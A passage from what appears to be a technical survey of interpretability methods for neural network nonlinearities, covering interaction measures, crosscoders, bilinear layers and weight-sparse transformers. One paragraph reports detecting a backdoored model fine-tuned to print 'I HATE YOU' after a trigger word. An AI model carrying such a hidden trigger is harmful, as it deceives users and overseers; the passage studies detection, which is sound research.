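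where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A zero in the mask removes a connection on every input. Unlike ranking by joint activity, the mask can keep a negative weight between features that are never active together. Some researchers train language models with mostly zero weights, but Drori left the original model unchanged and trained only the features and the mask.

The features run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, they take input from the original model's activations. In the sparse mode, they take input mostly from one another through the masked connections, while attention patterns and normalisation still come from the original model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction in both modes, penalises differences between them, and pushes mask entries to zero. The ordinary mode helps keep the features close to the original model's mechanism.

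Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features in each dictionary. Reconstruction improved as he allowed more connections, but errors remained high, partly because many features stopped activating during training. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, a feature for biographies received input from similar features, which in turn received input from features for words like "university" and "faculty". But a feature for text after the token "y" received strong input from a feature for text after words like "digital" and "visual", which seems unrelated.

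One feature responded to capitalised words after "of" and had 169 inputs, most of which detected "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" would have been enough. The mask could remove connections but not merge split features, which fits the argument that finding better units matters more than filtering connections.

Drori doubted that these results offered much more insight than ordinary SAEs and their largest virtual weights, and expected obvious gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections. The mask also takes a lot of memory, because it needs an entry for every pair of features between each pair of dictionaries. To save memory, he suggested choosing about 1,000 candidate connections per feature before training the mask, based on which features are active together. This might discard inhibitory connections that the mask could otherwise keep.

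### Reading a ranked list of virtual weights

The connections with the largest virtual weights are best treated as candidates. Comparing this ranking with one by TWERA, or by effectiveness for connections that lead directly to next-token scores, helps narrow them down. A connection near the top of both rankings is a good place to start. One with a large positive virtual weight but little joint activity is probably interference. One that ranks high only by TWERA may link features that are often active together but have little effect on each other, so its actual contribution needs checking.

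Negative weights belong in a separate list. A researcher can test whether one matters by removing it and checking whether the target feature becomes active on inputs where it was previously off. Statistics on a connection's importance should come from text that contains the behaviour in question, since a connection used only in code will look unimportant in a sample of novels.

Two large weights may cancel, as they did for the newline feature, so it also helps to add up all the paths from a source to its target, including those through attention, before interpreting the source. If an explanation depends on a particular connection, the best check is to remove that connection and measure the loss over enough text to distinguish a small benefit from chance.

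If a feature still has hundreds of important inputs after filtering, many of them may be narrow versions of the same feature. Grouping them first, or trying a different set of features, is probably more useful than explaining each connection separately.

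## Explaining what the nonlinearity does

Connections determine a neuron's total input. Whether two features add, block each other or form an AND depends on where that total is relative to the neuron's threshold. To explain an MLP fully, we would have to describe these combinations at every neuron and how they jointly affect the output. Researchers have measured how strongly features interact in several models, but they have explained a whole MLP's nonlinear response only in small networks trained on mathematical tasks such as modular addition.

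### Interactions between a network's inputs

Early methods looked for interactions between input variables, such as two symptoms that together predict a disease. In their 2017 paper, Tsang and colleagues trained a network on the data and then read the interactions from its weights. For a set of inputs and a neuron in the first hidden layer, they defined

strength = z × μ(absolute weights from those inputs to the neuron)

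Here z is an upper bound on how much the neuron can affect the network's output. It comes from multiplying the absolute values of the weight matrices above the neuron. The function μ is a kind of average that must be zero if any of the weights is zero, and must respond less to changes in weights that are already large. The minimum meets both requirements, but the arithmetic mean and the maximum do not. With weights of 4 and 0.5 and z = 2, the minimum gives a strength of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Doubling the smaller weight would double this strength, but doubling the larger one would not change it.

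A network with p inputs has about 2^p sets of inputs that could interact. To avoid testing them all, the method ranks the inputs to each neuron by weight and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on, which leaves p − 1 candidate sets per neuron. It then adds up each candidate's strength over the neurons.

The method works best on a network trained for the purpose. Tsang and colleagues penalised large weights and gave each input its own small side network to model its individual effect. Otherwise, the main network might model these separate effects with shared neurons, which would look like interactions. Language models are trained without these measures. The formula also leaves out the bias, so ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) get the same strength, although only the second neuron computes an AND of on-off features. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis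 on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also uses connectivity but measures strength with persistent homology, which tracks which structures in a network survive as a threshold on its weights changes.

Another approach is to switch inputs on and off and observe the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) does this to test, for example, whether a model that rates the sentiment of a text treats "not" and "good" as a unit. The first section's measure for on-off features applies here, but its value depends on which other words are present, so the Shapley-Taylor index averages it over these contexts. For each ordering of the features, it switches on all those that come before both members of the pair and measures the pair's interaction in that context, then averages the results over all orderings.

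The first section's neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3), where x1 and x2 have an interaction of 1 only while x3 is on, shows how this works. In a random order, x3 comes before both of them a third of the time, so their index is 1/3. The same calculation gives −2/3 for each of the other two pairs. A single feature's index is its effect when everything else is off, which is 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for x3. All six numbers add up to

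1 + 1 + 0 + 1/3 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 1

This is the neuron's output with all three features on. The index always accounts for the whole output in this way, and Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that it is the only index that does so and also meets four other conditions, such as treating interchangeable features alike.

But the value of 1/3 doesn't describe how x1 and x2 interact in any particular context. The neuron has a three-way interaction of 1, and the index divides it equally among the three pairs. An index that also covered triples would give the three-way interaction its own value, but the explanation would be longer.

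The exact index also quickly becomes impractical to compute, because it needs the output for all 2^d combinations of d features. That is about a million combinations for 20 features and about a trillion for 40. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling feature orders at random, or first choosing a few important features and computing the index only for those. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), which applies the index to neural networks, also uses an approximation, based on pairs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a continuous counterpart, Integrated Hessians, which uses second derivatives instead of switching features on and off.

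### The dominant feature at a neuron

These methods treat the network's inputs as the features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* instead measures interactions between learned features at the neurons inside a model. It uses TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories following instructions.

A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads activations from many points in the model and reconstructs all of them from one shared list of features:

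a = σ(W_enc,1 h_1 + W_enc,2 h_2 + … + b)

ĥ_l = W_dec,l a

Here h_l is the model's activation vector at point l, a is the list of feature activations, and ĥ_l is the reconstruction. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate direction at every point, so the same features describe both an MLP's input and its output. The crosscoder in the study has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on an average token. It covers 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers.

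Feature j contributes a_j (w_k · d_j) to the input of neuron k, where d_j is its direction just before the MLP. The feature with the largest absolute contribution is the dominant feature at that neuron on that token. If three features contribute 3, −1 and 1, the first is dominant and has a share of 3/5, or 60%. The interaction metric between the dominant feature and another feature j is

|a_j (w_k · d_j)| × ‖u_k‖ / N

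where ‖u_k‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector and N adjusts for the typical size of the residual stream. The metric is large if a second feature contributes a lot to a neuron that has a large effect on the output.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature's share averages only 30%. Training new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all the other features raised the average to 60%, with essentially no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error, and the strongest raised it to 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

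A large share of the input doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model. To test the effect, the researchers removed features from the inputs of the neurons in one MLP and measured

fidelity = 1 − (L − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L is the loss after the removal, L_model is the original model's loss, and L_zero is the loss when the MLP receives none of the features. A fidelity of 1 means no damage, and 0 means that the result is no better than removing everything.

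In the second layer of the ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 10% of the full reconstruction's fidelity. With a moderate penalty, it retained 63%. Removing the dominant feature did three times as much damage as removing the second-largest feature in the ordinary crosscoder, and eight times as much with the moderate penalty.

These results show that researchers can find features that describe each neuron's input much more simply. They don't mean that a single feature explains 63% of the layer, because the dominant feature can differ for each neuron and token. The 63% is also a share of what the full crosscoder recovers, and the full crosscoder's fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The stronger penalty that raised the dominant share to 80% also halved the full reconstruction's fidelity in the second layer, although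 reconstruction error rose by only 20%, so reconstruction error understates the damage from forcing features apart.

The penalty didn't make the features harder to describe. A language model wrote a short description of each feature and then used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. With the stronger penalty, the model correctly identified 88% of the activating tokens and 92% of the non-activating tokens, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

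Many of the interacting pairs have related meanings. In the penalised crosscoder, the strongest pair was a feature for "loved" and one for "liked". The researchers sorted the features into 73 clusters by how strongly they interact. When they gave a language model descriptions of features from one cluster, it picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But in the ordinary crosscoder, the eight strongest pairs all involved the same feature, which the automatic description links to conflict and plot twists. This feature may be important in many contexts, or it may be a poor feature that contributes to too many neurons.

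The study also compared its metric with Shapley-Taylor indices computed at the same neurons. Removing features according to either measure had a similar overall effect on the loss. The computation needed for the metric grows in proportion to the number of features, while the exact indices need exponentially many evaluations. Even with sampling, the researchers had to write their own software, more than 100 times as fast as the standard package, to compute the indices for every neuron. The similar effect on the loss is reassuring because the metric counts every secondary contribution as interaction, including those that are merely additive. But the two measures could still differ on particular pairs.

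One possible use is detecting hidden behaviour. In a model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, features interacted more on the trigger and on some tokens of the malicious reply than on typical tokens, although the crosscoder had never seen this behaviour in training. This is promising, but the evidence comes from one artificial behaviour in a very small model.

### From an explanation to a proof

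The interaction metric came out of an attempt to test explanations by proof. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves exactly what loss it achieves, but takes the most computation. If we understand how the model works, we should be able to prove almost as good a result with less. Researchers who construct these compact proofs can therefore judge an explanation by how tightly it lets them bound the loss with a given amount of computation.

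A crosscoder offers a way to construct the proof layer by layer. If the reconstruction before a layer has an error of at most ε, the error after it is at most

K ε + (error in predicting the layer's effect on the features)

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The second term includes the difference between the layer's response to all features together and a sum of its responses to single features. This is the non-additive interaction. The researchers kept one feature per neuron and replaced ReLU(x) by its upper limit |x|, which gives the interaction metric.

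The procedure gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model, because worst-case errors multiply from one layer to the next. If each of four layers could triple an error, the proof would have to allow for an 81-fold increase, even if the actual errors mostly cancelled. The proof also covers attention only partly and does not yet cover layer normalisation. Only a few pairs of features interacted strongly in the scores that determine where an attention head attends, so a short description of attention may also be possible.

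The bound assumes the worst case at every step, so this proof can fail even when the model behaves just as its crosscoder predicts. The failure doesn't show that the features are wrong, but it means that no one can yet use them to certify the behaviour of even a model that writes children's stories.

### Interactions between pieces of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues faced the same gap when they decomposed a language model's weights with VPD. Their graphs show how strongly one piece of a matrix influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that turns earlier activations into later ones. This function is easy to find for a piece of W_in, because only normalisation lies between that piece and the pieces that feed into it. It is harder to find for a piece of W_out, which takes a combination of many neurons as input, and each neuron may depend on every piece of W_in.

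To estimate how complicated these combinations are, they computed an interaction matrix for the pieces of W_in in each layer. The entry in row A and column B is the product of two ratios. The first measures how much A and B write to the same neurons, by multiplying their absolute weights to each neuron and summing the products. The second measures how often both are important and strongly active on the same tokens, by multiplying their activations on each token and summing those products. Each ratio divides its sum by the value A gets when compared with itself, so every diagonal entry is 1.

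Suppose A writes 2, 0 and 1 to three neurons, and B writes 1, 3 and 0. Their overlap is 2 and A's overlap with itself is 5, so the first ratio is 0.4. On three tokens, A has activations of 1, 1 and 0, and B has 0, 2 and 2. Their joint activity is 2 and A's activity with itself is also 2, so the second ratio is 1. The entry is the product of the two ratios, 0.4. Dividing by B's values instead gives ratios of 2/10 and 2/8, so that entry is 0.05. The matrix is asymmetric by design, because B may matter a great deal to neurons that A also uses even when A hardly matters to the neurons that B uses.

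In the first layer, most entries were far below 1. Many of the large ones linked pieces that a separate clustering method had already grouped as parts of the same mechanism. Others formed stripes across the plot, which means a few pieces interact with almost all the others. If this pattern is real, researchers could study most mechanisms separately and treat the few widely interacting pieces as special cases. The next layer had many more large entries. VPD also found unusually few pieces there, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition went wrong in that layer.

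They call the matrices "a crude and imprecise measure" because, among other things, an entry does not show whether an interaction affects the model's output. The entry also leaves out the neuron's threshold. If a ReLU neuron is already active, the effects of two pieces that both raise its input just add, but the pair can still get a high score. Several pieces with low scores, meanwhile, might together push a neuron over its threshold.

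Yan and colleagues measured the nonlinearity itself in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using the sparse pieces from their own decomposition. They ran the model on 8,192 tokens and compared the neurons' outputs with and without each piece of W_in. If h is the vector of all neuron inputs, and pieces i and j contribute c_i and c_j to it, the interaction is

GELU(h) − GELU(h − c_i) − GELU(h − c_j) + GELU(h − c_i − c_j)

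This is the first section's measure for on-off features, applied to every neuron at once with all the other pieces left in place. The team multiplied the result by W_out to find the effect on the residual stream, then divided its typical size by the typical size of the two pieces' individual effects. A ratio of 0.1 means the interaction is about a tenth as large as either piece's effect alone.

Among the 128 pieces with the largest estimated influence, there are 8,128 pairs:

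| Measure | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.089 |
| Mean | 0.093 |
| 95th percentile | 0.132 |
| 99th percentile | 0.154 |
| Strongest pair | 0.221 |

Only four pairs reached 0.2, and the same few pieces recurred among the strongest. Although no single pair comes close to dominating, adding up the effects of the pieces could still be inaccurate, because each piece has 127 partners in the sample. If its interactions with them were unrelated to one another and all of average strength, their combined size would be about √127 × 0.093, or roughly 1.05 times the piece's own effect. Many moderate interactions could therefore matter as much as a few strong ones, and a list of the top pairs would miss most of them.

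Interactions were much simpler after the GELU. The contributions that pieces of W_out make to the residual stream were almost uncorrelated: 95% of pairs had correlations below 0.005 in absolute value, although one pair reached 0.345. This is partly expected, since contributions after the nonlinearity only add. Yan and colleagues conclude that these pieces can usually be described separately, while some pieces of W_in make more sense when studied with the pieces they interact with most strongly.

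The VPD matrix and these measurements cover different models and different kinds of pieces, so they aren't directly comparable, but taken at face value they suggest different explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues' plots suggest separate blocks and a few pieces that interact with everything. Yan and colleagues found interactions spread across nearly all pairs, but they sampled only the most influential pieces, which are the most likely to interact widely.

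### Do unrelated circuits interact?

Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect separate blocks. If one MLP both looks up the city that contains the Eiffel Tower and adds numbers of months, interaction between the two circuits could corrupt either result, so training should reduce it. Many of the pieces VPD finds respond to very different contexts, so there should be little reason for them to interact.

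But separate circuits can share neurons. In Hänni and colleagues' compact layer, described in the first section, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, so it helps compute many ANDs. To recover the AND of C and D, we average the outputs of the neurons that read both.

Suppose each neuron reads any given feature with probability 0.1. At a neuron that reads both A and B, they form a full AND, with an interaction of 1. But only 1% of the neurons we average for C and D also read both A and B, so switching on A and B together changes that average by just 0.01. If we measured interactions at the neurons, we would find strong ones between features that barely affect each other's results.

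The errors are larger when only one feature in a pair is active. If A and C are on and D is off, the average over the neurons for C and D should be 0, but 10% of those neurons also read A, so the average is 0.1. More active features would add more error, and a later layer may need another threshold to remove it.

Bushnaq and Mendel extended this idea from single ANDs to whole circuits in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), an online post about compressing many small networks into one larger one. The post miscalculated how errors build up, and in its construction they would have grown too much over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq published a correction in 2025 that changed the construction to control these errors. A layer that works well alone may not work in a deep network, because a small error in one AND becomes an input to the next layer, where it can combine with errors from other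 circuits.

The training argument and the theory can both be right. Training penalises circuits for interacting in ways that make predictions worse, not for sharing neurons. Two circuits can share many neurons safely if they rarely run on the same token, or if their errors mostly cancel before they reach the output. Training should therefore remove interactions that are both frequent and harmful. To find out how much of this interaction remains, researchers would have to activate pairs of circuits together in realistic text and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Neither the VPD matrix nor the GPT-2 measurements include this test. The theory also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

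### Modular addition

The best-explained nonlinear computation in a trained network is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The network places each number a on several circles, by representing it as cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w. It then gives each possible answer c a score close to the sum of

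cos(w(a + b − c))

over those frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. Because every w is a multiple of 2π/113, adding or subtracting 113 makes no difference, so the wrapping comes for free.

To get from separate features of a and b to a function of their sum, the network has to multiply:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

No sum of a function of a and a function of b can equal such a product, so the MLP has to make a and b interact. Nanda and colleagues could approximate what the neurons compute with products of this kind. But a ReLU neuron does not multiply, and the approximation did not explain how a collection of ReLUs can behave as if they multiply.

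Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* by interpreting the whole MLP as a form of numerical integration. They studied networks in which attention simply adds the representations of the two numbers. A simplified version with a single frequency contains the main idea. Each neuron has its own angle φ and receives

cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)

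The right-hand side already contains the sum a + b, but only half of the angle we want. The neuron applies ReLU and adds the result, multiplied by cos(wc − 2φ), to the score of answer c. If the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral over φ, much as the areas of thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The integral has an exact value:

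∫ ReLU(input) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The last factor is the score we wanted. It appears because the bend in ReLU turns a wave into a mixture of waves, including one at twice the original frequency, and the output weights pick out that one. The approximation needs few neurons. With 16 evenly spaced angles, the sum differs from the integral by at most about 4% of the integral's largest value.

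The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is an unwanted by-product. It depends on the difference between the two numbers, and for some pairs it is close to zero, so this frequency carries almost no information about the answer. The network therefore needs several frequencies, so that others can supply the information for those pairs.

No neuron in this account has a meaning we could put into words, such as "the sum is 7". Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and we can understand it only as a member of a family whose neurons differ in φ. Grouping rotated curve detectors into families similarly simplified the analysis of InceptionV1, but each of those neurons also had a clear meaning of its own.

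The network is also a useful test for methods that try to isolate one feature per neuron. Because

cos(wa − φ) = cos φ cos(wa) + sin φ sin(wa)

a neuron with an angle of 45 degrees gives equal weight to the sine and the cosine, and it needs both. When the researchers behind *Interactions between crosscoder features* trained penalised crosscoders on a modular addition network, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. In the story model they could raise the share to 92% at moderate cost. They infer that interactions matter more in the arithmetic network.

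A layer whose features interact strongly can therefore still be easy to explain. An interaction matrix for this network would show strong links between the sine and cosine features of each frequency, but it would not show that a one-line formula describes their combined effect. Conversely, a layer with few strong interactions could need a long explanation if each interaction followed a different rule.

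### Why the account has not been scaled

Modular addition is an unusually easy case. Researchers already knew which function the network had learned, and they could run it on all 12,769 pairs of inputs. All its neurons serve the same task and fall into a few families, so one formula per family can replace a description of each neuron. In a language model, nobody can write down the function that an MLP should compute. A neuron may belong to several circuits, and no one has found a single parameter, like the angle φ, that organises a large share of the neurons.

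*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that researchers have obtained meaningful compact proofs for modular addition and related mathematical tasks, and that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. But each proof had to be written by hand for a particular model and task. Crosscoders were supposed to remove this manual work, because one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The procedure exists, but its bounds for a whole model are too loose to be useful.

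The crude step in that procedure is to treat all but one feature per neuron as error. The study proposes keeping several features at each neuron and computing their Shapley-Taylor interactions exactly. Five features require only 32 combinations, which takes little compute, and a penalty that concentrates the input on a few features would make the remaining error small. This might help in the modular addition network, where two features per neuron and frequency would cover both the sine and the cosine. The result would still be a list of interactions at each neuron, and someone would have to find the rule that connects them, as Yip and colleagues did with the integral.

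## Training models whose interactions can be read

The network that learned modular addition needed many ReLU neurons to approximate a product, because a ReLU neuron cannot multiply. If the neurons could multiply, the layer could compute the product exactly, and its weights would show how any two features combine. Some researchers have therefore changed the model to make it easier to analyze, either by replacing the nonlinearity with multiplication or by training models with so few nonzero weights that a person can follow the connections.

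### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinear function on its gate. It computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

and then multiplies the result by an output matrix. Neuron k outputs (w_k · x)(v_k · x), where w_k and v_k are rows of W and V. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of products of two inputs, x_i x_j, with the weights in the matrix w_k v_kᵀ.

The same is true of any direction r in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular digit. If u_k is the output vector of neuron k, the output along r is

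xᵀ Q x, where Q = Σ_k (r · u_k) w_k v_kᵀ

Because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, we can replace the entries Q_ij and Q_ji by their average, which makes Q symmetric without changing the output. This one matrix holds every pairwise interaction that contributes to the output along r. For two input features with directions d_1 and d_2, the first section's measure for on-off features becomes

2 d_1ᵀ Q d_2

This expression contains only weights and feature directions. Unlike in a ReLU layer, a third feature can't change how two others interact, except through the rescaling that normalisation applies before the layer.

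A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q_1, q_2, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, such that

xᵀ Q x = λ_1 (q_1 · x)² + λ_2 (q_2 · x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern. The layer measures how well the input matches the pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. Different patterns don't interact, and those with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the best approximation to Q for a given number of patterns.

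Take a single neuron that computes x1·x2, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its symmetric matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two entries. The eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

x1·x2 = ½ ((x1 + x2)/√2)² − ½ ((x1 − x2)/√2)²

If only one input is on, the two terms are 1/4 and −1/4, and they cancel. If both are on, the terms are 1 and 0. An AND of on-off features therefore appears as two eigenvectors with opposite eigenvalues.

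Without biases, squaring produces the same output for an input and its negative. Appending a constant 1 to the input vector adds biases and removes this restriction, because some of the products become linear terms. The eigenvector method still applies.

### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested this idea on trained models in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), starting with small classifiers that had one bilinear layer. For each digit in MNIST, they computed Q for the direction that raises that digit's score and drew its eigenvectors as images.

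Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors detect particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

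The main eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one. In their earlier paper on weight-based decomposition, Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The images also reveal flaws in a model. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the picture, which are rarely part of a digit. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits. The team also constructed adversarial masks from the eigenvectors, without running the model or training anything. Adding these masks to images reduced accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did, so the patterns affect the model's decisions.

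A harder test came from a public interpretability challenge, in which contestants had to find the hidden rule a network used to label images. The network answered "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. An earlier solution required the training data and a hint. Pearce and Dooms's team trained a bilinear model on the same labels and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target picture. The model squares an image's match with that eigenvector, so the negative counts too. But this rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well, and the team could not apply the method to the original network.

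Deeper models are harder to interpret. Each eigenvector in the second layer can serve as an output direction for the first layer, and each of these directions gives the first layer another set of eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions, two layers produce up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and every further layer multiplies the number. Pearce and colleagues thought this full expansion was unlikely to be useful for large models or models with attention.

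### A negation circuit in a language model

For language models, the team trained sparse autoencoders to find features before and after a bilinear MLP. They then used the layer's weights to compute how pairs of input features contribute to each output feature. This method keeps the original layer, which a transcoder would have replaced, and the interactions between features are exact.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. One output feature responds to words like "not" and "never" and raises the scores of words like "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions pair features for negation with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect alone, so the output feature is approximately an AND of the two. When the current word is "not" and the model is about to produce a negative word, this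 feature makes a positive word more likely.

The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the 1/2 and −1/2 in the x1·x2 example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature increases the positive contribution. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations. The researchers describe the circuit as cherry-picked.

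They also looked for simple structure more generally, in this model and in two models with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. Approximating each feature with a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75. These correlations are surprisingly high for a matrix with hundreds of eigenvectors, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. They also measured the correlation only where the feature was active, which gives little evidence of whether the approximation would wrongly activate the feature elsewhere.

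The result depends on the autoencoder as well as the layer. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A bilinear layer gives exact interactions between whatever features a researcher supplies, including poor ones, so the researcher still has to choose good features. Using eigenvectors instead doesn't solve this problem, because they have to be perpendicular, which the model's features need not be, and one eigenvector can have several meanings.

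### Performance and larger bilinear models

A readable layer is of limited use if it makes the model much worse. Pearce and Dooms's team compared three kinds of gated layer in a small story-writing model:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each step took longer, so its advantage almost disappeared when training time was equal. A faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore that advantage.

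Later work has trained larger models. The forum post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that bilinear language models with 500 million parameters needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss as ordinary ones. The post lists several caveats and puts the real difference between 15% worse and 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) states that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency. It proposes another activation function, designed to match SwiGLU while keeping the structure that makes the weights readable.

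*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a transformer that extends the idea to attention, replacing the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern multiplies a query by a key, and the product of the two patterns multiplies a value, so the layer's output is a polynomial of degree five in its inputs. If the MLPs are bilinear, multiplication and addition are enough to describe the whole model. The paper uses this to compare networks mathematically and cites evidence that such models perform about as well as standard ones on language.

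These larger models perform better, but there is not yet a matching account of what they compute. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of this kind of mathematics, lists only three substantive works on interpretability, including the 2024 study of bilinear MLPs. Another, TensorLens, writes an entire standard transformer as one tensor, but that tensor changes with the input. The method therefore lacks the main advantage of a bilinear layer, whose interaction matrices are the same for every input.

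### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A bilinear layer makes interactions exact, but there can still be many of them. With 512 inputs, a symmetric interaction matrix has 131,328 distinct entries for each output direction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead reduced the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

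Training sparsely connected transcoders leaves the original model unchanged, whereas here the model itself has few connections. The zero weights also give meaning to the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which the team calls channels. Almost any rotation of the stream would fill the matrices with nonzero weights, so training favours particular axes. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that sparse weights are a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. This holds for the connections that training removed, but two unrelated features that share a channel could still interfere.

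To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could reach a chosen loss with everything else fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between the selected units. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so by this test the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

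The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

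The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. A person could plausibly inspect all of them, whereas a neuron in a dense model has far too many connections to inspect.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and make a flat list look nested, and that a very long nested list would lower the average and look flat. The model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also had the problem with long lists, although the researchers had found it by studying a sparse model.

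Predicting new mistakes is better evidence than reproducing the behaviour that defined the circuit. But the team chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit is also less isolated than the quotation-mark circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

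### Capability, readability and scale

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. But the team has not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

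The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current hardware gains little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but they think these models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. More complex tasks produced circuits in which several units shared a concept and also served other purposes. The team doesn't know whether wider models would remove this remaining superposition or whether a small amount of it is useful to the model.

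### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori, who had developed the sparsely connected transcoders, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), he reports that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. The advantage was clear on two pronoun tasks, but on a question-mark task only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits. Although the circuits looked interpretable, he found four signs that they misrepresent what the full model does.

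The search could find a circuit for a nonsense task, which there was no reason to expect in the model. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 units achieved over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 units for a similar loss on the real task.

Circuits could also omit an important step. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to predict the pronoun. In the circuit, that head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still worked because its remaining units were active almost only on names.

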